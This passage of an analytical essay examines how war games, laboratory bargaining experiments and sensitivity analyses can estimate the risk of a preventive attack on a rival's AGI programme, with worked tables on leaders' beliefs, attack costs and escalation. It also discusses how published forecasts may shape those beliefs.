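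"Aggressive" also covers more than attacks. Players who feared falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Speeding up America's progress belongs in a model of the race rather than in an estimate of the risk of preventive attack. RAND's main findings describe how the players reasoned but do not report how many chose each response.

The number of players was probably modest. Girven, a member of RAND's game team, writes that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, had 119 participants in ten sessions on an AI-designed virus. At that size, six sessions of Two Moonshots would have involved 70 or 80 people. Players in the same session also heard each other's arguments, so their opinions were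 not independent. If the correlation between their answers was 0.3, then 78 players in six groups would provide about as much information as 17 people questioned separately.

### Games with rival teams

In Two Moonshots, all the players advise the same president. In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as rival governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The attack rule assigns this same motive to a convinced government that is behind.

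The game can't show how common that motive would be in reality. It is about a race to advanced AI, and its designers want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. A player who treats AI as an ordinary technology is therefore probably misreading the game, though a real leader who did the same might be right.

The people running a game also affect what happens in it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator may well be right, but the number of invasions in such games would partly reflect moderators' opinions.

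Few games can show how Chinese officials would read an American move, because Americans often play both sides. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with an American team and a Chinese one. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The Americans had misjudged how the Chinese team would interpret their moves, which is an error in a second-order belief. One simulation can't establish how often such errors occur, but it is evidence against a model in which each government correctly reads the other's intentions.

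### A randomised game about a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, came closer to a proper test in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which has a treaty with Orange State, a small country in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike.

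CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple was using it. The players did not know that the organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would get worse in each of three rounds.

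In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups applied about the same pressure on average, but in different ways. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know preferred moderate steps that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. These made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% for players who knew. Those who did not know also wanted more diplomatic contact, to find out what Purple's AI could do.

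In the third round, Purple struck Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes. Players who didn't know about it hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, because they hoped a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know. The difference was statistically significant.

Random assignment made hawks equally likely to end up in either group, which rules out the explanation that weakens the Two Moonshots result. The finding is still fragile, because CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups and only this one was significant. If knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant difference about 26% of the time.

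CSIS treats the five comparisons without a significant difference as evidence against the claim that AI makes crises escalate, but groups of about 15 players are too small to support that conclusion. If ignorance of a rival's AI raised the share of players choosing some option from 30% to 60%, a study of this size would probably not detect it. CSIS itself wants more players, including more from outside the United States, and more levels of AI to compare.

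The experiment also varied how much players knew about a rival's AI, not how powerful they thought it was. Purple's AI was software for analysing intelligence and helping commanders decide, far short of AGI. Green was responding to an attack, so none of its strikes was preventive. The first round, before the fighting started, is the most useful for estimating the risk of preventive attack. In that round, uncertainty led experienced people to probe and to talk, but not to apply more pressure overall. RAND's work on AGI had left open whether uncertainty would make leaders bolder or more careful, and in this game the effect seemed to depend on whether the fighting had begun.

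A war game about AI does not necessarily measure fear of a rival's AI. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, describes a Hoover Institution game in which people from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how best to use their own new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. Their choices could show how far people trust their own AI, which matters for accidents and escalation, but a government considering a preventive attack is worried about a rival's AI.

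### Bargaining in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments test the logic of the commitment problem directly, without AI, China or the rest of the setting. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), pairs of students played a version of Fearon's model. The first player offers the second a share of a prize worth 1. If the second accepts, they divide the prize and may go on to another period with a new prize. If the second refuses, each pays 0.2, and a lottery decides who gets this prize and all later ones.

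The second player has a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first period but only 30% in every later one, so this player represents the declining state, and refusing the first offer represents a preventive war. Tingley set the chance that the game would continue after each period at 30% for some students and 70% for others, and everyone knew the figure.

When the chance of continuing is 70%, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average, so the lottery is worth 0.7 × 3.3 − 0.2, or about 2.1, to the declining player. The most that player can get from peace is the whole first prize plus whatever a weak player can get later, or about 1.6. When the chance of continuing is 30%, the game is more likely to end before the player becomes weak, so peace can be worth more than the lottery.

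| | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lottery to the declining player | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Value of the best possible peace | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| First offers refused, according to the model | 0% | 100% |
| First offers refused by the students | 51% | 63% |

Each version had 36 students, in three sessions of 12. The percentages in the last row come from the second half of the experiment, after everyone had practised. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 8% of the time. The difference is clearer without the very low offers, which almost everyone refused. Among offers of at least half the prize, students refused 45% in one version and 61% in the other.

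The players responded to the expected future, but much less than the model predicts. Even in the version where peace was possible, half of the offers failed, partly because the first players offered too little. They needed to offer 0.73 and offered an average of 0.63. They had started at 0.56, so they were learning. The gap between the two versions also grew with practice. A leader who has to decide about AGI will have had no practice, which is a reason to expect behaviour further from the model than that of Tingley's students.

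Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separately tested Fearon's two explanations for war, the commitment problem and private information. Conflict became much more common when players faced a commitment problem. Once power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Quek thought the results agreed with Japan's decision for war in 1941. If the same is true of governments, better intelligence about a rival's present strength would do little to prevent a war while the rival was still rising fast. However, an effect too small for an experiment to detect could still matter between nuclear powers.

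Expectations about the economy affect conflict, as well as expectations about a rival's rise. In a game that Villeval and co-authors based on the idea that rising and established powers are drawn into war, players chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. They fought most when the economic outlook was getting worse and least when it was improving. Leaders who think AGI will make every country richer might therefore be less inclined to fight over it than leaders who expect one country to take everything. The attack rule can represent the belief that every country will gain as a smaller L, the loss from a rival's success.

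Beliefs about intentions also mattered in a laboratory experiment on reassurance. Players cooperated less often than theory predicted, and whether reassurance worked depended heavily on how much trust there was at the start. This suggests caution about the earlier calculations, which simply assumed how much a promise from Washington would lower Beijing's fear.

Survey experiments come closest to varying the belief that matters most here, because researchers can tell different people different things about the future. When researchers described a situation in which the United States was losing power to a rival, support for using force rose as the shift in power became larger and more obvious. Respondents gave many reasons, only one of which was worry about whether the rival would keep its word. The result supports the direction of the effect that the attack rule predicts, but survey respondents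 do not have to order the attack or live with the retaliation.

### What a model can use

Six sessions of a game are too few to estimate an attack rate for use in a model. If players attacked in two of six sessions, the true rate for such players could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. More sessions would narrow that range, but games begin with a crisis, so they can't show how likely the crisis is. If players attack in a third of games, and a crisis like the one in the scenario has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the yearly risk is under 2%.

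It is also unclear whether players attack more or less readily than real leaders would. They lose nothing if an attack goes wrong, and a session without action is dull, so they may be bolder. But a student cheated by a partner loses a few dollars, while a president may fear for the country's survival, and that fear could make a real leader quicker to strike. Experimenters reply that models of war depend on the pattern of gains and losses, not their size, and that the laboratory reproduces the pattern. This is a good defence of using the experiments to test the theory, but it gives little reason to apply their percentages to governments.

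AI players could solve the shortage of war-game sessions. According to a War on the Rocks article, they can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. A researcher could give each AI player a different belief about AGI and keep everything else the same. The article correctly adds that many runs measure the model's behavior precisely, but they do not measure how Trump or Xi would behave. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with expert players in a simulated US–China crisis and found differences in their behavior, so the added precision may not apply to human leaders.

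People who run war games mostly do not claim to estimate how often something would happen. Girven says that the goal of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness", meaning that they should show which decisions and capabilities a government would need. They are also meant to show where experts' intuitions agree and differ. These aims seem right, and they make the games more useful to a modeller than a doubtful percentage would be. Two Moonshots shows that advisers who fear a rival's AGI consider racing and negotiating as well as attacking, and that their advice depends on how long they think they have. A model whose only options are to attack or wait will therefore overstate how often fear leads to an attack.

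Under the attack rule, a leader whose estimate of the danger rises from 24% to 26% switches from certain peace to certain attack. The students in Tingley's experiment did not switch so sharply. It would also be more realistic to let the chance of an attack rise gradually with the leader's estimate, with some chance of a mistake on either side of the threshold. How steep the rise should be is still a guess, because we can't infer what a government would do from a difference of 12 percentage points among students playing for about $20.

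The organisers of a war game could measure the effect of belief on experienced players by telling half of them that AGI would probably be decisive, telling the other half that it probably would not, and keeping everything else the same. They would need about 80 independent decisions from each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise in attacks from 20% to 40%. RAND's Breakwater (April 2026), a two-player game about preventive action under uncertain AI progress, would suit this test better than a committee game because 160 games would need at most 320 people. Committees of 13, each making one decision, would require more than 2,000 people, and RAND would need about three years to run them at 52 sessions a year.

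## How far the estimates move when assumed beliefs change

Nobody has run an experiment of that size, so an analyst has to assume what leaders believe about AGI. The analyst can test how much those assumptions matter with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs and recalculating the estimate. Rough guesses are good enough if the estimate hardly moves, but if it swings between 0% and 30%, it depends mostly on the guesses.

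In the attack rule, with L at 0.8 and s at 0.5, an attack would avoid a loss of 0.4 × q × r × u. The doubter puts the chances q, r and u at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the avoided loss is 0.024. The believer puts all three at 0.8, so it is 0.205. The cost of an attack, C, is 0.10 unless an example gives another figure.

### Changing one belief at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and hold the others fixed. This table starts with the doubter's beliefs and raises one of them, first to the believer's level and then to certainty.

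| Belief raised | Avoided loss at 0.8 | Avoided loss at certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AGI gives a decisive advantage (q) | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| The rival gets it first (r) | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| The rival uses it against the leader's state (u) | 0.038 | 0.048 |

Every figure is below 0.10, so the doubter never attacks. The believer, who differs from the doubter only in these three beliefs, does attack. The beliefs are multiplied together, so an analyst who raises only one at a time would wrongly conclude that beliefs about AGI hardly matter.

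The result also depends on which leader's beliefs the analyst starts with. If the believer's q falls to the doubter's 0.3, the avoided loss drops to 0.077 and the believer holds back. If only r or only u falls to the doubter's level, the believer still attacks. Raising only the doubter's q to the believer's level doesn't change the doubter's decision, so an analyst who starts with the doubter would think q is irrelevant.

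### Changing several beliefs together

A better method is to vary all three beliefs and count how often the leader attacks. Suppose each belief independently has a 30% chance of being high, at 0.8, and is otherwise at the doubter's level. There are then eight possible leaders.

| Beliefs that are high | Avoided loss | Chance of such a leader |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.205 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% |
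| q and r | 0.128 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3% |
| q and u | 0.102 | 6.3% |
| r and u | 0.077 | 6.3% |
| q only | 0.064 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7% |
| r only | 0.048 | 14.7% |
| u only | 0.038 | 14.7% |
| None | 0.024 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% |

The leaders in the top three rows attack, so the chance of an attack is 2.7% + 6.3% + 6.3%, or about 15%. Real models have more inputs, each with many possible values, so analysts have a computer draw thousands of combinations at random (Monte Carlo simulation), but the principle is the same.

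Variance-based methods divide the uncertainty in the outcome among the inputs. Variance measures how much the outcome differs from one draw to the next. For each input, these methods calculate the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

| Belief | Chance of attack if it is low | Chance of attack if it is high | Variance removed by learning it alone | Variance left if it is the only unknown |
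|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0% | 51% | 42% | 83% |
| r | 9% | 30% | 7% | 34% |
| u | 9% | 30% | 7% | 34% |

If an intelligence agency could learn only one of these things, it should find out whether the leader thinks AGI would be decisive. If the leader doesn't think so, there will be no attack at this cost, whatever else the leader believes.

The three shares in the fourth column add up to 56%. The other 44% comes from combinations, because a high r matters only if q is high too. Most of this effect comes from the threshold for deciding to attack. Combinations account for only 11% of the variance in the size of the avoided loss.

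The higher the cost of an attack, the more an analyst needs to know about the whole set of beliefs. If the cost rises to 0.15, only a leader with all three beliefs high will attack. Each belief alone then accounts for about 6% of the variance, and combinations of beliefs account for 81%. An agency that learned one belief was high would still put the chance of an attack at only 9%.

### Why an average can hide the risk

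Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a leader is the doubter and a 10% chance that the leader is the believer. The average avoided loss is

0.9 × 0.024 + 0.1 × 0.205 = 0.042.

This is well below the cost of 0.10, so a model that uses the average predicts no attack. A model that keeps the two possibilities separate predicts a 10% chance of an attack. The average describes a mildly worried leader, and the analyst does not think any such leader exists.

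Averaging the beliefs before multiplying them slightly increases the error. The averages are 0.35 for q, 0.44 for r and 0.53 for u, which give an avoided loss of 0.033.

An average can also exaggerate the risk. If the doubter and the believer are equally likely, the average avoided loss is 0.114, and the model predicts that an attack is certain even though the true chance is 50%.

An average avoided loss of 0.042 is consistent with a chance of attack anywhere from zero to almost 42%. The chance could be zero if every possible leader is mildly worried. It could be almost 42% if that share of possible leaders sees an avoided loss just above 0.10 and the rest see no danger. Besides asking China specialists how seriously Beijing takes AGI and averaging their answers, analysts should therefore ask them how likely it is that the leadership is, or will become, fully convinced.

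### Beliefs that move together

The 15% estimate assumed that the three beliefs were independent. They may instead rise and fall together, with a 30% chance that all are high and a 70% chance that all are low. Each belief still has a 30% chance of being high, but every leader is now either the doubter or the believer.

| Cost of an attack | Chance of attack if beliefs are independent | Chance of attack if they move together |
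|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 66% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 2.7% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

At a cost of 0.10, correlation between the beliefs doubles the risk of war. At a cost of 0.15, it multiplies the risk by eleven, because only a leader who holds all three beliefs attacks at that cost, and such leaders are rare when the beliefs are independent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%).

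For low-cost attacks, the effect reverses. At a cost of 0.03, one high belief is enough to justify an attack, and 66% of leaders have at least one if their beliefs are independent, compared with 30% if the beliefs move together. A model that wrongly treats beliefs as independent would therefore overestimate the risk of minor sabotage and underestimate the risk of much more serious attacks.

Beliefs about AGI are probably somewhat correlated. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts people's expectations into a few very different outlooks. In one of them, AI is a winner-take-all contest and losing it means complete subordination. A leader who adopts that outlook has both a high q and a high u. A single dramatic breakthrough by a rival could also raise q and r together. Nobody has measured how strong the correlation is. An analyst who thinks the two columns of the table are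 equally plausible would put the chance of an attack at 23% for a cost of 0.10 and 16% for a cost of 0.15.

In the bottom row the correlation makes no difference. An attack that costs 0.25 is not worthwhile even for the believer, who would avoid a loss of only 0.205. With s and L at these values, a leader who was certain of all three points would avoid a loss of 0.40, so no belief about how powerful AGI will be, who will get it or what they will do with it could justify an attack that costs more. An attack can exceed that limit even if war is not certain, since a sure loss of 0.02 plus an even chance of a war that costs 0.8 comes to 0.42.

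The zeros in the bottom row depend on a sharp threshold for attacking, which the students in Tingley's bargaining experiment did not show. Suppose the chance of an attack rises steadily, from zero when the avoided loss is half the cost to certainty when it is one and a half times the cost. At a cost of 0.10, this changes almost nothing. At 0.25, the chance of an attack rises from zero to about 1% if beliefs are independent, and to about 10% if they move together. The cost would have to reach 0.41 to bring that 10% back to zero. A high cost can still prevent an attack when beliefs are strong, but it has to be roughly twice as high if leaders sometimes attack when the avoided loss is smaller than the cost.

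### Where the forecasters disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues consider preventive conflict far more likely than Burdette and Demelash do, but the attack rule suggests that much of their disagreement has little to do with AGI.

Forecasts differ partly because some predict sabotage and others predict war. The cost of 0.10 for sabotage combined a certain loss of 0.02 with a 10% chance of a war that brings a loss of 0.8, so if 30% of possible leaders choose sabotage, the chance of war is only 3%. One forecaster could call conflict likely and another could call war unlikely using the same inputs.

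They also seem to disagree about the cost of an attack, C. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how easy it would be to sabotage an AI project, which implies a high s and a low C. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war because a nuclear-armed rival was doing something that looked harmless, though they think either might risk war to prevent a decisive advantage. Raising C from 0.10 to 0.25 lowers the chance of an attack from 30% to zero, with beliefs about AGI unchanged.

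Some of the disagreement is about AGI itself. Delaney puts the chance that developing superintelligence alone would bring a decisive advantage above 50%, while a commenter on Delaney's essay who had also investigated the question puts it below 10%. If a leader put this chance at 50%, and r and u at 0.8, an attack would avoid a loss of 0.128, so the leader would attack. If the leader instead put the chance at 10%, an attack would avoid a loss of 0.026, and only 0.04 even if r and u were both 1.

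These are analysts' views, but a forecast depends on what leaders believe. The same commenter expects governments to be sceptical too. Another commenter thinks superintelligence will look to governments mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that emerge gradually, as they did with computers. A forecaster could therefore agree with Delaney about the technology and still expect no attack, because leaders would not notice the danger in time.

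The chance of war rises with the chance of escalation until escalation is likely enough to deter an attack. Suppose again that 30% of leaders are believers, and that everyone judges the chance of escalation correctly. If an attack has a 10% chance of starting a war, the overall chance of war is 3%. At 20%, the expected loss from an attack rises to 0.18, but believers still attack, so the chance of war doubles to 6%. At 25%, the expected loss is 0.22 and nobody attacks, so there is no war. The chance of war peaks at about 7%, when escalation is almost likely enough to deter believers.

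The estimated chance of war rises sharply if leaders underestimate the risk of escalation. When believers think an attack has a 10% chance of leading to war and the true chance is 50%, the chance of war is 15%, five times what it would be if they were right. This error resembles the belief in 1914 that the war would be short. An analyst who varies only leaders' beliefs about AGI would miss it.

The calculation also changes if the United States and China are already at war for another reason. Delaney notes in an article for IAPS that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In the example, most of the expected loss from an attack comes from the risk of starting a war. Once a war has begun, only the sure loss of 0.02 remains, apart from any risk of making the war worse. The doubter would avoid a larger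 loss, 0.024, by attacking, so even the doubter attacks. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race makes war over Taiwan more likely, partly because so many of the world's advanced chips come from there. A forecaster who counts attacks during such a war will get a higher figure than one who counts only attacks that start a war.

### Published estimates

A brief search found no published estimate of the risk of AI-related war that shows how the risk changes with leaders' beliefs. The closest is Delaney's chain of probabilities for IAPS, which multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered by a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively, giving 42%.

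Delaney does not vary the chance that China expects disempowerment. The chance of an effective attack would fall to 18% if that figure were 30%, and rise to 54% if it were 90%.

That test changes one input at a time, which may be too narrow. Delaney expects the strength of China's convictions to determine how far it is willing to escalate, so the second probability should rise with the first. Suppose both probabilities are 30% if China is sceptical, and they are 90% and 80% if it is alarmed. The chance of an effective attack then ranges from 9% to 72%, compared with 18% to 54% when only the first probability changes. These figures, like the 42%, are not probabilities of war.

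Models of the race do vary their inputs, but to answer a different question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether two states would race to superintelligence or pause. It varies the size of the winner's advantage, the gap in the states' capabilities, and the uncertainty about the technology, and sorts the combinations into four "strategic worlds". In one, both states race though they know this will probably end in ruin, because each is more afraid of the other gaining the first-mover advantage. In another, both would prefer to pause together, but each fears that its rival would take the risk of racing on and win. In a third, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win and fears a catastrophe.

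Such a map is more useful than a single forecast because readers with different beliefs can find their position on it and see how close they are to a boundary. Someone could draw a similar map for preventive attack, with the strength of leaders' beliefs on one axis and the expected cost of war on the other. Under the attack rule, the boundary would pass through a combined chance of 25% at a cost of 0.10, 50% at 0.20 and 100% at 0.40.

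Abraham and colleagues treat the benefits of winning the race and the shared cost of acceleration as unrelated, and suggest that later models could link them. The link could matter as much as the correlation in the attack rule. In the earlier example, the gain from accelerating alone was 2 and the shared cost was 3, so restraint was stable. Suppose leaders come to think AGI is more powerful, and the prize for coming first rises from 10 to 18. The gain from accelerating alone doubles to 4, which exceeds the shared cost, so restraint is no longer stable. But if they also decide that a more powerful AGI is twice as dangerous, the shared cost rises to 6 and restraint stays stable. Whether greater belief in AGI leads to a race therefore depends on whether leaders also become more afraid of accidents.

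### Can anyone model a belief that nobody can measure?

Nobody knows what Xi or Trump privately expects from AGI, so a figure such as 0.8 is a guess that looks more precise than it is. But leaving beliefs out of the model also involves a guess, because using only the true state of the technology means assuming that leaders see it correctly. That is a much stronger assumption than a range of possible beliefs.

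Often an analyst doesn't need to measure a belief precisely. At a cost of 0.10, the analyst only needs to know whether the leader puts the combined chance of the three points above or below 25%. At a cost above 0.40, the analyst doesn't need to know anything about the three beliefs.

A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival's leader is a believer who will attack, and another thinks it is 15%. The victim would lose 0.3 in an attack. A measure that prevents the attack at a loss of 0.01 is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 3.3%, so both advisers should support it. If the loss is 0.03, the measure is worthwhile only above 10%, and they will disagree. In that case the objection holds, because the decision depends on a number that neither adviser can defend.

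### Will beliefs simply follow the technology?

Leaders' present beliefs may not matter much if they will learn the truth as AI improves. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* takes roughly this view. It assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, at least once AI has automated most AI research. If progress is predictable, or rivals can see it, countries that are behind eventually realise that they will lose everything unless they act. They are then likely to strike, starting a highly destructive war.

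Yet this argument requires visibility, so it still depends partly on what leaders believe. Without visibility, a country that is behind might never find out that it needs to attack.

Leaders' beliefs can also lag behind AI capabilities for a long time. Rendall and colleagues think that AI researchers' reliance on coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, but they still expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that uncertainty about superintelligence may clear up too late, after relations between the great powers have broken down or someone has built a system that nobody can control.

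The risk of attack depends on whether leaders become convinced that AGI will be decisive while an attack can still work. Suppose AGI will be decisive, and each year there is a 20% chance that new evidence convinces a sceptical leader. Each year that the leader remains unconvinced, there is a 30% chance that the rival finishes building AGI or becomes invulnerable to attack. The leader is then convinced in time in 45% of cases. If evidence accumulates faster and the yearly chance of convincing the leader is 40%, the figure rises to 69%.

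So even if leaders' beliefs do follow the technology, that is a poor reason to leave them out of an estimate, which would still need to account for how quickly they follow. Faster learning also does not necessarily make war less likely. Better evidence prevents a needless attack if AGI is going to disappoint, but it gives a leader a reason to attack while there is still time if AGI is going to be decisive.

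### Can an analyst get any answer by choosing the beliefs?

The hardest objection to answer is that the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes. In the example of the doubter and the believer, the model predicted a 10% chance of attack because the analyst had assumed a 10% chance that the leader was a believer. An analyst who wanted to report 40% could assume 40%. The calculation shows that the average is misleading, but it is not evidence that the right figure is 10%.

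Even so, an analyst cannot use the model to predict an attack that costs more than 0.40 without also changing s or L. The model predicts an attack that costs 0.25 only if the leader puts the combined chance above 62.5%, which means being about 86% sure of each point. An analyst who reports a high risk of a costly attack therefore has to defend the claim that leaders are, or will be, that sure. Readers can judge that claim more easily than a bare probability of war.

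Analysts can also check their assumptions against past cases. In 94% of the cases in Bas and Coe's data, governments did not attack although a rival seemed close to a nuclear weapon. If an analyst's assumptions imply that most of those governments would have attacked, the assumptions are probably wrong for AGI as well. The comparison is rough, because a leader might fear AGI either more or less than one more nuclear state.

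Analysts can also publish the ranges before they calculate the result, and take each range from people who do not know what the result will be. These steps do not make the assumed beliefs accurate, but they make it harder to choose ranges to fit a conclusion, which is the main danger when the inputs are so uncertain.

### When a forecast changes the belief

A forecast that AGI will bring decisive power can itself affect the risk of war, because it can reach the leaders whose beliefs determine that risk. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can tell policymakers in depth how powerful AI may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful machines will bring stability when they arrive. Clark doubts that most people's immediate answer, that policymakers should know, settles the matter, because the leaders most likely to attack are those who believe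 in AGI's power.

Publishing a forecast of war can raise the risk of war if it changes leaders' beliefs. Suppose believers always attack, other leaders never do, and the chance that a leader is a believer is 5% plus half the risk of attack that analysts publish. Publishing a risk of 5% raises the true risk to 7.5%, and publishing 7.5% raises it to 8.75%. The forecast matches the true risk only at 10%, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. If leaders' beliefs rise by four fifths of the published figure instead of half, the forecast that matches the true risk is 25%.

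Some of the talk about a race already comes from people who gain from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a letter in which OpenAI told the US government that the country needed to stay ahead of China. It also cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who held that there was no real race and that American companies had used the idea of one to attract resources and argue for less regulation. Such claims can influence officials even if the people making them mainly want money, and sincere arguments can too. Delaney ends his essay on bargaining and war by saying that it made him think an AI-caused war was more likely than he had thought.

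Warnings can also reduce the risk if they lead governments to protect themselves or negotiate. In the earlier example, hardening data centres was enough to deter the believer from attacking. A warning that created more believers but also led to this much hardening would prevent the attack.

There is very little evidence about which effect is stronger. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with 42 people recruited from a chat channel connected with LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the US president and hearing from advisers that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have made them expect more cooperation. But with about 21 people in each group, the experiment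 could reliably detect only a very large effect. The participants' predictions may also have little to do with what a frightened president would do.

Keeping quiet is also risky. A government that has never thought about AGI will not harden its data centres or open talks with its rival, and it may learn how powerful AGI is only from the rival's breakthrough, when it has weeks to decide. So Clark's dilemma is partly about what else people tell leaders when warning them. A briefing that convinces the doubter that AGI would be decisive raises the loss an attack would avoid from 0.024 to 0.064, and the doubter still does not attack. If the briefing also convinces the doubter that a rival is about to win the race, the figure rises to 0.128 and the doubter attacks.
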